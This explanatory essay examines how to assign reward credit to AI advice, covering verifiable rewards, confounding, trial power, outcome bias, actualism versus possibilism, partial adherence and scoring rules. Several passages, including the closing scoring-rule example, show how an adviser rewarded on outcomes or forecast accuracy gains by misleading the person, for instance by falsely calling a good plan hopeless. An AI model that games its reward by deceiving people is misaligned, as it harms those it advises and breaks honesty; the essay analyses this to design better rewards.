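# Credit assignment for AI advice: how to reward guidance whose value depends on what people do with it

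## Why advice is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook (second edition, 2018) is a standard introduction, say two features distinguish the method. The learner must discover by trying which actions earn reward, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. This delay creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much an earlier action contributed to a result. For example, a chess player who wins after sixty moves can't tell from the win alone which moves were responsible.

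Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as estimating the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. In their toy example, the first of several moves alone decides whether the player reaches the prize. After a correct first move anything works, so the later moves deserve no credit, even though they belong to a winning run. Credit is therefore a comparison with what some other action would have brought. A common measure is the advantage,

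A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s),

where q(s, a) is the average return after action a in situation s, and v(s) is the average return from the same situation when the learner behaves as it usually does.

Advice is hard to reward because its result depends on what someone else does with it. The adviser may be a person or an AI system, but the person advised, such as a patient, a judge or a shop owner, makes the decision.

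### When a program can check the answer

Language models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming through training on tasks where a program can compute the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this setup. A checking function replaces the learned model of human preferences and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, presented in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Its reward is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if not, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding correct answers, without giving it human reasoning to copy, according to Scientific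 American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, explains that this approach is so attractive because nobody has to demonstrate how to solve a problem if a program can check the result.

Credit assignment is still a problem in these tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) on average for each problem in a hard mathematics competition, and a single reward at the end covers all of them. Common training methods give every token the same credit. This is crude, but it works tolerably because the problem doesn't change. A trainer can draw a dozen solutions from the same starting point and favour whatever the successful ones did.

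This works less well on longer tasks. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, a run took about 64 turns. If the step at turn 3 is wrong, whole-run scoring gives the same penalty to dozens of sound steps after it. Developers can also restore the system to its state just before a step, take a different step, and compare the two outcomes. Zhang shows that if the restoration is exact and both branches continue under the same rules, the average difference in outcomes is an unbiased estimate of what the step contributed.

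Automatic checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive statistical corrections for these errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Checkers also capture a narrow idea of quality (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and they extend poorly to fields such as finance, where valid answers can be worded in many ways (*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, 2026).

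Advice poses a separate problem because a program has no correct answer to compare it with. The program could easily match the words "Take the fixed-rate mortgage", which are as unambiguous as "42", but whether the advice was good for a particular borrower depends on what she does next and on where interest rates go over the following decade.

### From advice to outcome

Advice changes what a person believes, the belief changes what she decides, and the decision, together with many other factors, produces the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that in many settings the value of an AI system's output lies in the consequences of the user's later decisions rather than in the text itself. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system whether to open a second branch, and success means the business is in profit two years later. Credit for the advice can be lost at each step between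 the system's answer and that result.

Advice can fail at uptake, the extent to which it changes what the person advised does. Suppose an AI system advises a business owner to expand. The advice changes nothing if she had already decided to expand, and she may well ignore it if she had decided not to. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. The tiebreaker often sided with the AI system when it was correct, whereas people who disagreed with correct advice did not adopt it often enough. When someone ignores correct advice, a reward based on outcomes depends on what she did instead.

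The step from advice to belief can also go wrong when she does listen. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who receives advice and then decides how much more to find out, when finding out takes time or money. Advice that leaves the owner fairly confident may lead her to skip a market survey that would have told her more than the advice did. More informative advice can thus lead to a worse decision even when everyone acts rationally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a less rational failure, in which people treat an AI recommendation as new evidence although it rests largely on what they already know. In that model, AI assistance is never the best arrangement when the person and the AI share a lot of information. Both results concern idealised decision makers, and how often they apply to shop owners is an open question.

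Circumstances matter too, even with perfect advice and known uptake. In the simple model of *When not to help* (2025), AI advice contains no errors. Anyone who follows it decides correctly, and anyone who ignores it decides as well as the difficulty of the task allows. If u is the chance that she follows it and α her chance of deciding correctly alone, her chance with advice is

u + (1 − u)α,

so the advice adds u(1 − α). Let half of the people follow it. On an easy task, where they get 90% right unaided, the advice adds 5 points. On a hard one, where they get 40% right, it adds 30. The advice was flawless both times, and a reward equal to the gain would be six times larger in the second case. An adviser who cannot see which case applies has little to learn from the difference.

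Other events also affect the shop, such as a competitor closing or the street flooding. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that noisy and delayed feedback makes it hard to tell lucky results from the results of informed decisions. They have games and robots in mind, where the noise is mild by comparison. Two years is also a long time to wait for a training signal, since the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

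Asking the owner to work out the causes herself may not help. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2024) compared people in a navigation task with delayed feedback against models that used three different rules for assigning credit for a late result to earlier steps. None of the rules fully explained how people learned, and running a shop is much more complicated than navigating to a goal.

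### The result that nobody sees

The hardest part of rewarding advice is knowing the counterfactual, what would have happened had the advice been different or absent. Statisticians describe this in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each shop owner has two, one if she gets the advice and one if she does not, and the effect of the advice on her is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe that difference directly.

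Comparing shop owners who got the advice with those who did not is misleading when there is confounding, meaning that a hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome and makes one look like the effect of the other. For example, if an adviser recommends expansion mainly to owners whose shops are already thriving, expansion will look more beneficial than it is.

Confounding can exaggerate the credit or, worse, make it impossible to tell from the data whether the credit is positive or negative. Zhang constructs a small example of the second problem. In terms of the shop owners, suppose half have a large order in hand, which the adviser can see but the record leaves out. The adviser tells those with an order to expand and the others to wait, and they all comply and succeed.

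| Owner | Advice | Result | Result of the opposite advice, case A | Result of the opposite advice, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large order in hand | Expand | Success | Failure | Success |
| No large order | Wait | Success | Success | Failure |

In case A, telling everyone to expand would always lead to success, and telling everyone to wait would lead to success half the time, so "expand" is the better advice by 50 percentage points. In case B, it is worse by 50 points. The record is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

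One solution is to record everything that influenced both the advice and the result, then compare similar owners who received different advice. The other is to assign the advice at random, so that the hidden causes even out between the groups. Researchers have begun to run such randomized trials on AI advice, including one in Kenyan primary care.

### Helping on average and earning the credit

People often confuse the question of whether an adviser helps on average with the question of which piece of advice deserves credit for a particular result. A trial can answer the first question, but its cost depends heavily on how many people follow the advice.

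Take advice that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% among those it moves. A trial has two arms, one group that gets the advice and one that does not. By convention researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, with a 5% risk of announcing one that does not. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, teaches the approximation

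power = Φ(|τ|√N / 2σ − 1.96),

where τ is the effect, N the number of people in both arms together, σ the spread of the outcome (about 0.5 for an even chance of success) and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If the advice moves everyone, τ is 0.10, and about 400 people per arm give the required power.

If the advice changes what only 30% of recipients do, and those people are otherwise like the rest, the average effect of offering it falls to 3 points. Statisticians call this average, which includes people who ignored the advice, the intention-to-treat effect. Detecting it takes about 4,400 people per arm. With the original 400, the power would be roughly 13%, so the trial would most likely detect no effect, and someone might wrongly conclude that the advice was useless.

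The sample a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of take-up. The economist David McKenzie writes in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* that a trial needs 4 times the sample at 50% take-up than it would at full take-up, 16 times at 25%, and 100 times at 10%. Take-up here means the difference between the two arms. If 80% of advised owners expand, and 60% would have done so anyway, the difference is 20 percentage points, and the trial needs 25 times as many people.

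McKenzie later qualified the rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, showing that power falls more slowly if the people who stand to gain most are also the most likely to take up the offer. In an example based on a financial-education experiment, halving take-up cuts power from 99.7% to 64.7% when take-up is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4% when people sort perfectly by benefit. At 5% take-up, the trial is underpowered even with perfect sorting. The people who would gain most can also be less likely to take up the offer, since badly managed firms, for example, may not know that they are badly managed. This seems a real worry for advice, which is presumably most valuable to people who are confidently mistaken.

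Assigning credit in an individual case is harder, and a larger trial does not solve the problem. Suppose a trainer thinks a piece of advice is equally likely to be helpful, giving owners who follow it a 60% chance of success, or worthless, leaving their chance at 50%. If one owner follows the advice and succeeds, the probability that it was helpful rises from 50% to about 55%. If she fails, it drops to about 44%. If the trainer does not know whether she followed it, and only 30% of owners do, those probabilities are about 51% and 48%. By comparison, one run of a proof checker establishes whether a proof is valid.

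Even exact averages don't determine how the advice affected each owner. Suppose advice changes what 100 owners do, and 60 of them succeed instead of the 50 who would have succeeded without it. If the advice harmed no one, it caused 10 of the 60 successes. But the totals would be the same if it made 50 owners succeed who would have failed and 40 fail who would have succeeded. The advice could therefore have caused anywhere from one in six to five in six of the successes.

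Reinforcement learning can tolerate random noise in the credit for each conversation, because the noise averages out over many conversations. Confounding remains, however, and more data only makes the biased estimate more precise. Averaging out the noise also takes many people. Comparing two ways of answering a single kind of question takes about 8,800 people at 30% uptake. For fifty kinds of question it takes 440,000, and someone must follow all of them for two years. A company with a popular chatbot could find that many users, but it would have more trouble finding out how their shops did.

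### What could stand in for a checker

One response is to replace an outcome criterion, which judges advice by its results, with a process criterion, which judges it by how the adviser reached it and what the adviser knew at the time. An adviser who studies the accounts and the local market before recommending a second branch would pass even if a flood then ruined the shop, while one who tossed a coin would fail even if the branch did well. A process-based reward can be given the same day and doesn't depend on luck. However, someone has to decide which processes are sound, and that judgment is only as good as the evidence that those processes lead to better results.

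Several kinds of evidence could supply the reward. Economic theory about advisers who do not make the final decision can suggest what to base the reward on. Courts and professional bodies have long judged advice by the adviser's skill and loyalty, and experts can turn such standards into rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. The person advised can rate the advice, but a rating at the end of a chat is largely a prediction of how the advice will turn out. Laboratory experiments can directly measure whether people follow advice, though usually with low stakes. Records of past decisions contain real outcomes but may be confounded. Randomized trials remove the confounding, but they are slow and need the sample sizes given above. When the outcome is years away, an earlier measurement, called a surrogate, may be used instead. Developers can also have a language model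 simulate the person advised and try different advice from the same starting point, provided that the simulated reactions resemble a real person's.

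## Whether good advice can be defined apart from its results

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose under uncertainty, have long held that good advice can be defined apart from its results. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis in the 1960s, treated a good decision as one that follows logically from what the decision maker knows and wants, whether or not it leads to a good outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards compared a decision to a bet, whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on who wins. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote Edwards's remark and describe the distinction between good decisions and good outcomes as basic to the profession.

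The distinction between a good decision and a good result is easy to accept when someone bets her own money. It is harder to accept for advice, because the adviser and the person who decides know different things, and that person may not carry out her decision.

### Good advice that ends badly

Decision theorists measure the quality of a bet by its expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

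EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o),

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if she takes option a, u(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The best option is the one with the highest total.

In one of Baron and Hershey's test cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. If he rates a successful operation at 100, death in surgery at 0, and ten more years with pain at 70, the operation has an expected utility of 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92, against 70 for going without it, so an adviser should recommend it. If a hundred men like him follow that advice, about eight will die from the operation, even though they received the same advice as the men who survived.

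The figure of 70 is the patient's own. If he dreads an early death enough to rate ten years with pain at 95, an adviser with the same medical facts should tell him to decline. Good advice therefore depends on what the person wants, and, as Baron and Hershey note, an observer can't learn the decision maker's utilities from how a decision turned out.

### Judging advice after the fact

Baron and Hershey tested whether people outside the profession judge decisions separately from their outcomes. They gave students pairs of decisions that differed only in how they turned out, told them all the probabilities, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Four of the five experiments used rating scales.

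| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | Scale | Average advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical choices | −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical choices | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, by type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between money gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Choices a doctor makes for an undecided patient | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

In the first experiment, students rated the doctor's decision to operate on the heart patient 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. A rating of 1 meant "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too", and −0.05 amounts to judging that operating was no better than not operating.

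The gambles leave even less room for hidden information, because a fair roulette wheel determines the outcome. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he passed up also affected their ratings. When he instead took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

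Baron and Hershey's Experiment 4 comes closest to advice. The patient can't decide and asks the doctor, who knows that the patient will accept whatever he recommends. Other staff perform the operation, so the doctor's surgical skill doesn't matter. Baron and Hershey analysed only the ratings of students who said that the outcome should not count, and those students still favoured the doctor whose patient did well. They also rated his likely future competence 3.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

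In the fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose gambles on their behalf. A red card won both of them $20. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck or from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The student who lost both draws had therefore made a better decision than the one who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

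These were small groups of students, and many ratings did not change (46% of the pairs in the first experiment got equal scores). But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 online participants, which found the same effect.

Anyone who collects rewards from human graders should probably hide the outcome from them, because telling them to ignore it is not enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but outcomes still biased their ratings.

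Outcomes are fair evidence of how good a decision was when the grader doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that if a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. In their experiments, they removed this reason for relying on outcomes by telling the students everything relevant. A grader who reads the full transcript of a conversation with an AI adviser is between these two cases, because the transcript may leave out things the adviser could have known.

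### Whose evidence counts

If the quality of advice depends on the odds, it also depends on whose information is used to estimate them. Philosophers distinguish two senses of "ought" that differ in this respect. The fact-relative (or objective) sense takes into account all the facts, including those nobody knows, while the evidence-relative (or subjective) sense takes into account only the information the person has. The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) describes what a person ought to do in the fact-relative sense as what an ideal observer would advise and hope that she chooses. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to make the wisest choice given the available evidence.

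Frank Jackson's drug example, which the philosopher Fred Feldman retells, pulls the two senses apart. Dr Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness without curing it completely. One of B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, and she has no way of telling which is which. With a utility of 100 for a cure, 80 for relief and 0 for death, the options look like this:

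| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill should obviously prescribe A. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug for John, so she knows that she ought not to prescribe it in the fact-relative sense.

Suppose a trainer waits until the facts are in and gives an adviser one point for naming the drug that was really best. Recommending A never earns a point, and guessing between B and C earns a point half the time, so training would produce an adviser that gambles with patients' lives. If the trainer instead sets the reward equal to John's utility, recommending A earns 80 and guessing earns 50 on average. Actual results, averaged over many patients, therefore favour the same advice as the evidence-relative standard, and the damage in the first scheme comes from comparing each recommendation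 with the best answer in hindsight.

The miners puzzle adds a second person. The web page *The miners paradox* reproduces it from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane's paper *Ifs and Oughts* (2010). Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. They will save everyone if they block the right shaft, but all ten miners will drown if they choose wrong. If they block neither, the water divides and only the lowest miner drowns. The rescuers think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one would result in five expected deaths, and they ought to block neither.

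But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it follows that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the obvious answer that they should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane concluded that the fault lies in *modus ponens*, the rule of inference that goes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Andrić's *The Case of the Miners* defends the evidence-relative view, on which blocking neither is right and the two "if" statements are false in the sense that creates the paradox.

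Suppose an adviser hears tapping from shaft A and tells the rescuers that they ought to block A. This is plainly good advice. But if "ought" depends only on the rescuers' evidence, her statement was false when she began to speak, because on their evidence they ought to block neither shaft. A natural reply is that her statement changes their evidence and so becomes true once they believe it.

The rescuers may believe the adviser to varying degrees. If p is their confidence that the miners are in A, blocking A loses 10(1 − p) lives in expectation and blocking neither loses one, so blocking A is better only when p is above 0.9. Rescuers who think the adviser is right four times out of five should therefore ignore her, since acting on her word would lose two lives in expectation. In that case she gave good advice, they were right not to follow it, and a miner drowned. It is sensible to judge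 each party on what that party knew.

That standard has a loophole, because an adviser who never asks questions can meet it by giving advice that fits the little she knows. The evidence used to judge her advice therefore has to include what she could easily have found out, at least where the answer might have changed her recommendation. Courts have long had to decide how much enquiry is enough when judging whether professional advisers were prudent.

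Vague advice raises a further problem. Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer argue that the rescuers can know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, because either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, and both are ways of blocking a shaft. The post *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the inference because someone who blocks "a shaft" may block the wrong one and kill everybody. Whether or not the inference is valid, "block a shaft" would be terrible advice from someone who knows which one to block.

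### Advising someone who won't follow through

An adviser and the person advised may agree on every fact about the world and still face a question about the person's future conduct. The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter developed in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before he presents it at a job interview. He will get a first-rate job if she agrees and writes the review, a second-rate job if she declines, because he will find a mediocre reviewer instead, and no job if she agrees but doesn't write it. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees to do it, she never will.

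Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her, while actualists hold that she ought to decline. As Jackson and Pargetter formulate the actualist view, an option's value is the value of what would actually happen if she took it, including what she would do later.

Each view has an awkward consequence. Possibilism implies that she ought to agree, however terrible the result of her failure would be. Actualism seems to excuse people from their duties because they have bad characters, and in extreme cases it implies that they ought to commit crimes. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

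Possibilists answer by separating unconditional obligations from conditional ones. They say Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review but, given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. The best actualist answer, in the post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), is that Procrastinate can't write next month's review today. Today she can only agree or decline, and choosing as if her later self will behave well is wishful thinking. If she can do something now to make herself reliable, that is one of her present options, and actualism implies that she should take it.

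Actualists also appeal to advice. They argue that a friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should surely tell her to decline, and that it would be odd if following good advice meant doing the wrong thing. Possibilists reply that the friend, too, must do the best that *he* can. He can't make her write the review, so the best he can do is get her to decline. Doug Portmore, the philosopher whom the post criticises, argues in this way that what a friend should advise can differ from what Procrastinate ought to do. The post responds that the act of advising is a distraction, since a benevolent onlooker who knew her would be exasperated to see her agree, whatever anyone had said to her.

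So actualists and at least some possibilists agree about what the friend should say, even though they disagree about her duty. The consequences of advice depend partly on how the listener will behave, so the adviser has to take that into account. This is true even when nobody's duty is at stake. Christopher Woodard gives the example of a nervous flyer who would buy a plane ticket and then fail to board. A travel adviser who ignored that would waste her money.

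Making good advice agree with good results can require dishonesty. Fred Feldman, defending possibilism, accepts that the best advice may be false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he hears, at a moment when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. Feldman says that one obviously shouldn't tell him to turn right. An AI system rewarded only for what people did next would have the same reason to mislead them, but less justification for doing so.

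Conditional advice to Procrastinate can be both useful and truthful. The friend can say that agreeing is best if she will write the review and that otherwise she should decline. Travis Timmerman describes a related position, hybridism, which has a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. Suppose a first-rate job is worth 100, a second-rate one 60 and no job 0, and q is the chance that she will write the review. Agreeing is then worth 100q and declining 60, so she should agree only if q is above 0.6. Using a probability also avoids assuming that there is already a settled fact about what she will freely do. *Probabilism* tries to do without the same assumption.

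Procrastinators tend to be optimistic, so she may put q at 0.9. The friend can then remind her that she finished three of the last ten reviews she promised. The reminder is true and relevant, and it leaves the decision to her. But it may not work, in which case a friend who cares only about the student would do better to lie.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) discusses a further complication raised by Jackson and Pargetter. They decide whether someone ought to do a particular thing by comparing it with what he would do instead, but they decide what he ought to do at a given time by comparing all the specific actions open to him. Suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and will kill someone if he doesn't gamble. Jackson and Pargetter would say that he ought to gamble, even though what he ought to do at that time is go to work. Credit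 for advice has the same ambiguity. Advice to gamble would greatly improve on what the man was going to do, but it would still be poor advice if he would have listened to someone who told him to go to work.

### Where the probabilities come from

Judging advice by its expected utility removes luck from the individual case, but results are still needed to estimate the probabilities. In a real hospital, a figure like the 8% in the heart case would come from counting how many of the patients who had the operation died.

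Small errors in that figure can reverse the advice. In some versions of Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey told the students that one study at the hospital put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%. For a patient who rates ten years with pain at 90, the operation is worth 96 if the risk is 4% and 88 if it is 12%, so he should have it only at the lower risk. An adviser could reason flawlessly from either study, and a grader who checked only the reasoning would pass both recommendations.

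Settling the matter takes data from many operations. If 8 patients in 100 die, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 3.5% to 15%, which covers both studies. If 80 in 1,000 die, it runs from about 6.4% to 9.9%, which is just narrow enough to justify recommending the operation to this patient.

An adviser is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 8% happen about 8% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single death can't show whether a forecast of 8% was right, so calibration can only be judged over many cases. Good advice also requires more than calibration. Suppose an operation to relieve pain carries a 2% risk of death for half the patients and 14% for the other half. An adviser who tells all of them 8% is perfectly calibrated. But if they all rate ten years with pain at 90, on a scale where death is 0 and ten years without pain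 is 100, it will recommend the operation to everyone and be wrong about half of them. Telling the two groups apart also requires results from both.

Even a long record of operations covers only part of the comparison. The estimate that the man would live to 65 without surgery has to come from patients who did not have it, and confounding can bias that estimate.

A process criterion therefore depends on results after all, although on results in many earlier cases and not in the case at hand. This gives no support to scoring a single piece of advice by its outcome, since the eight men who died still got good advice. Nor does it mean that every fault in advice takes outcome data to expose. In Experiment 2, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm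 in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

No test result could justify treatment, so the test has drawbacks and no benefit. A grader can work this out by calculation, but the students didn't. They gave the doctor who ordered the X-ray average scores of 11 and 17, depending on whether the woman turned out to have cancer, and the doctor who skipped it −9 and −1. Rewards based on these scores would have taught an adviser to order pointless tests, because ordering a test looks diligent.

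Some utilitarians turned to expected utility because nobody can know the actual results of an act in advance. But in most decisions, most people cannot do the calculations this requires for every option and every outcome. Feldman argues that the move to expected utility does not answer the objection that the theory is impractical.

The process view is weakest for decisions that don't repeat. Baron and Hershey observe that people can learn probabilities from outcomes only within a sequence of similar decisions. Heart operations form such a sequence. A shop owner's second branch could be compared with second branches in general or with the few new shops in her town, and the failure rates of those two groups may differ widely. Two careful advisers with the same data could choose different groups and give her opposite advice, and whether her branch survived would not show which adviser had chosen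 better.

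## Models of an adviser who does not make the decision

Advisers can increase some rewards without helping the person they advise. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models in which an adviser recommends or forecasts and someone else decides. These models omit most of a real consultation, but they can show exactly where a plausible reward fails.

### Advice that people follow some of the time

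Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study someone who makes a series of decisions, such as a doctor who treats a patient over several visits. She has a usual policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and an algorithm recommends a different one. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, so the policy she carries out is a mixture:

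π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base,

where π_alg is the recommended policy and π_base is her usual one. Her reasons for deviating don't enter the formula. She may distrust the algorithm, prefer her habits or know something the algorithm doesn't.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small example in which a mixture of two policies does worse than either one. In medical terms, a doctor's familiar treatment is worth 0.50, and a new treatment is worth 0.55 but needs an unfamiliar follow-up. If she starts the new treatment and then falls back on her usual follow-up, the patient ends up in a lasting bad state.

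| What the doctor does | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar treatment | 1 − θ | 0.50 |
| New treatment, recommended follow-up | θ² | 0.55 |
| New treatment, usual follow-up | θ(1 − θ) | −0.45 |

If she follows nine recommendations in ten, the average is 0.455, which is worse than with no advice. The average is lowest, at about 0.27, when she follows just under half of them, and the advice helps only if θ is above 0.95. Her habitual follow-up did no harm before the advice because she never started the new treatment, but it is dangerous once the advice leads her to start it.

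Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, some decision problem makes this loss arbitrarily large. They construct these problems for the proof. In their more ordinary examples, the loss is smaller and depends on the person's habits. In a machine-maintenance problem, advice that assumes full adherence loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return if the operator's habit is never to repair anything, and up to 4.01% if he usually repairs a machine once it has broken.

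Partial adherence can also help. If the doctor's usual follow-up is better than the recommended one, following half of the recommendations can be worth 0.775, which is more than either policy is worth alone. Partial adherence can beat both policies only when both have faults.

To find the best recommendation, the adviser works backwards from the last decision. The value of being in situation s is

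v(s) = max over a of [θ q(s, a) + (1 − θ) q(s, usual)],

where q(s, a) is again the average return after action a in situation s. The recommendation affects only the first term, so the adviser should recommend the action with the highest q. But q already allows for the person's later lapses. In the example, starting the new treatment is worth 0.55θ − 0.45(1 − θ), which exceeds 0.50 only when θ is above 0.95. Below that, the adviser should recommend the familiar treatment. An actualist would advise Professor Procrastinate in the same way.

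Advice computed this way never does worse on average than no advice, because the adviser can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. If the adviser knows only a range for θ, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. When a recommendation matches the doctor's habit, nobody can tell whether she followed it, which makes θ difficult to estimate and agreement with the advice a poor basis for reward.

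### When people follow some advice more readily

For a one-off decision, a single θ does not affect which recommendation is best, because the second term in the formula is the same whatever the adviser recommends. The best recommendation can change if people follow some advice more readily than other advice, or if following advice only partly does harm.

Suppose treatment A is worth +10 to a patient who completes it and −5 to one who abandons it, and 40% of patients complete it. Treatment B is worth +4 to a patient who follows it and 0 to one who doesn't, and 80% follow it. The expected values are

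A: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = +1
B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = +3.2.

An adviser who considers only how each treatment affects patients who complete it would recommend A, and most patients given that advice would end up worse off than if they had done nothing. A is the better recommendation only if more than about 55% of patients complete it.

The average would be higher still, at least 5.6, if the adviser could identify the 40% of patients who would complete A, recommend it to them, and recommend B to everyone else. Asking whether a patient finished her last course of treatment may therefore improve the advice more than further research on the treatments would.

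Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, use a general form of this calculation. They choose the recommendation r with the lowest expected loss,

J(r) = E[ℓ(a)], with a drawn from P(a | r),

where ℓ(a) is the loss from action a and P(a | r) is the probability that a person does a after hearing r. Their method learns from records of what people did after each recommendation, without knowing these probabilities in advance. In simulations of a driver following another car, it outperformed a method that ignored compliance, although the drivers' responses were synthetic.

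Sun and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, tested adjusted recommendations with workers in warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm recommends a box size for each order, and the workers can choose another. The algorithm ignored the fact that some items fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Sun and colleagues suspected that workers who chose larger boxes did so to save effort. They changed the recommendation for orders in which the worker had a more than 50% chance of overruling it. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

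The fall in packing time matters more than the fall in overruling, because any adviser can reduce overruling by telling people to do what they already do. The two figures don't show whether the new recommendations worked by accommodating the workers' habits or by correcting the algorithm's mistakes. People who overrule an algorithm are sometimes right. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite, merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

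### Why paying for accurate forecasts can fail

Instead of recommending an option, an adviser can forecast what each option would lead to and leave the choice to the person advised. Statisticians reward forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and the actual result into a score. Glenn Brier proposed the first for weather forecasts in 1950, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). One version is

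score = 1 − (y − p)²,

where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, her expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on what she says, and it is smallest when p = q, so she does best by stating her real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

The guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting which event the adviser has to predict. Suppose a shop owner will choose whichever of two plans the adviser rates more likely to succeed. Plan A has a 60% chance and plan B a 5% chance. If the adviser reports both honestly, the owner chooses A, and the adviser expects a score of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the adviser says A has no chance and reports B honestly, the owner chooses B, which raises the adviser's expected score to 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about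 0.95, but lowers the owner's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The lie about A doesn't reduce the adviser's score because nobody tries A.

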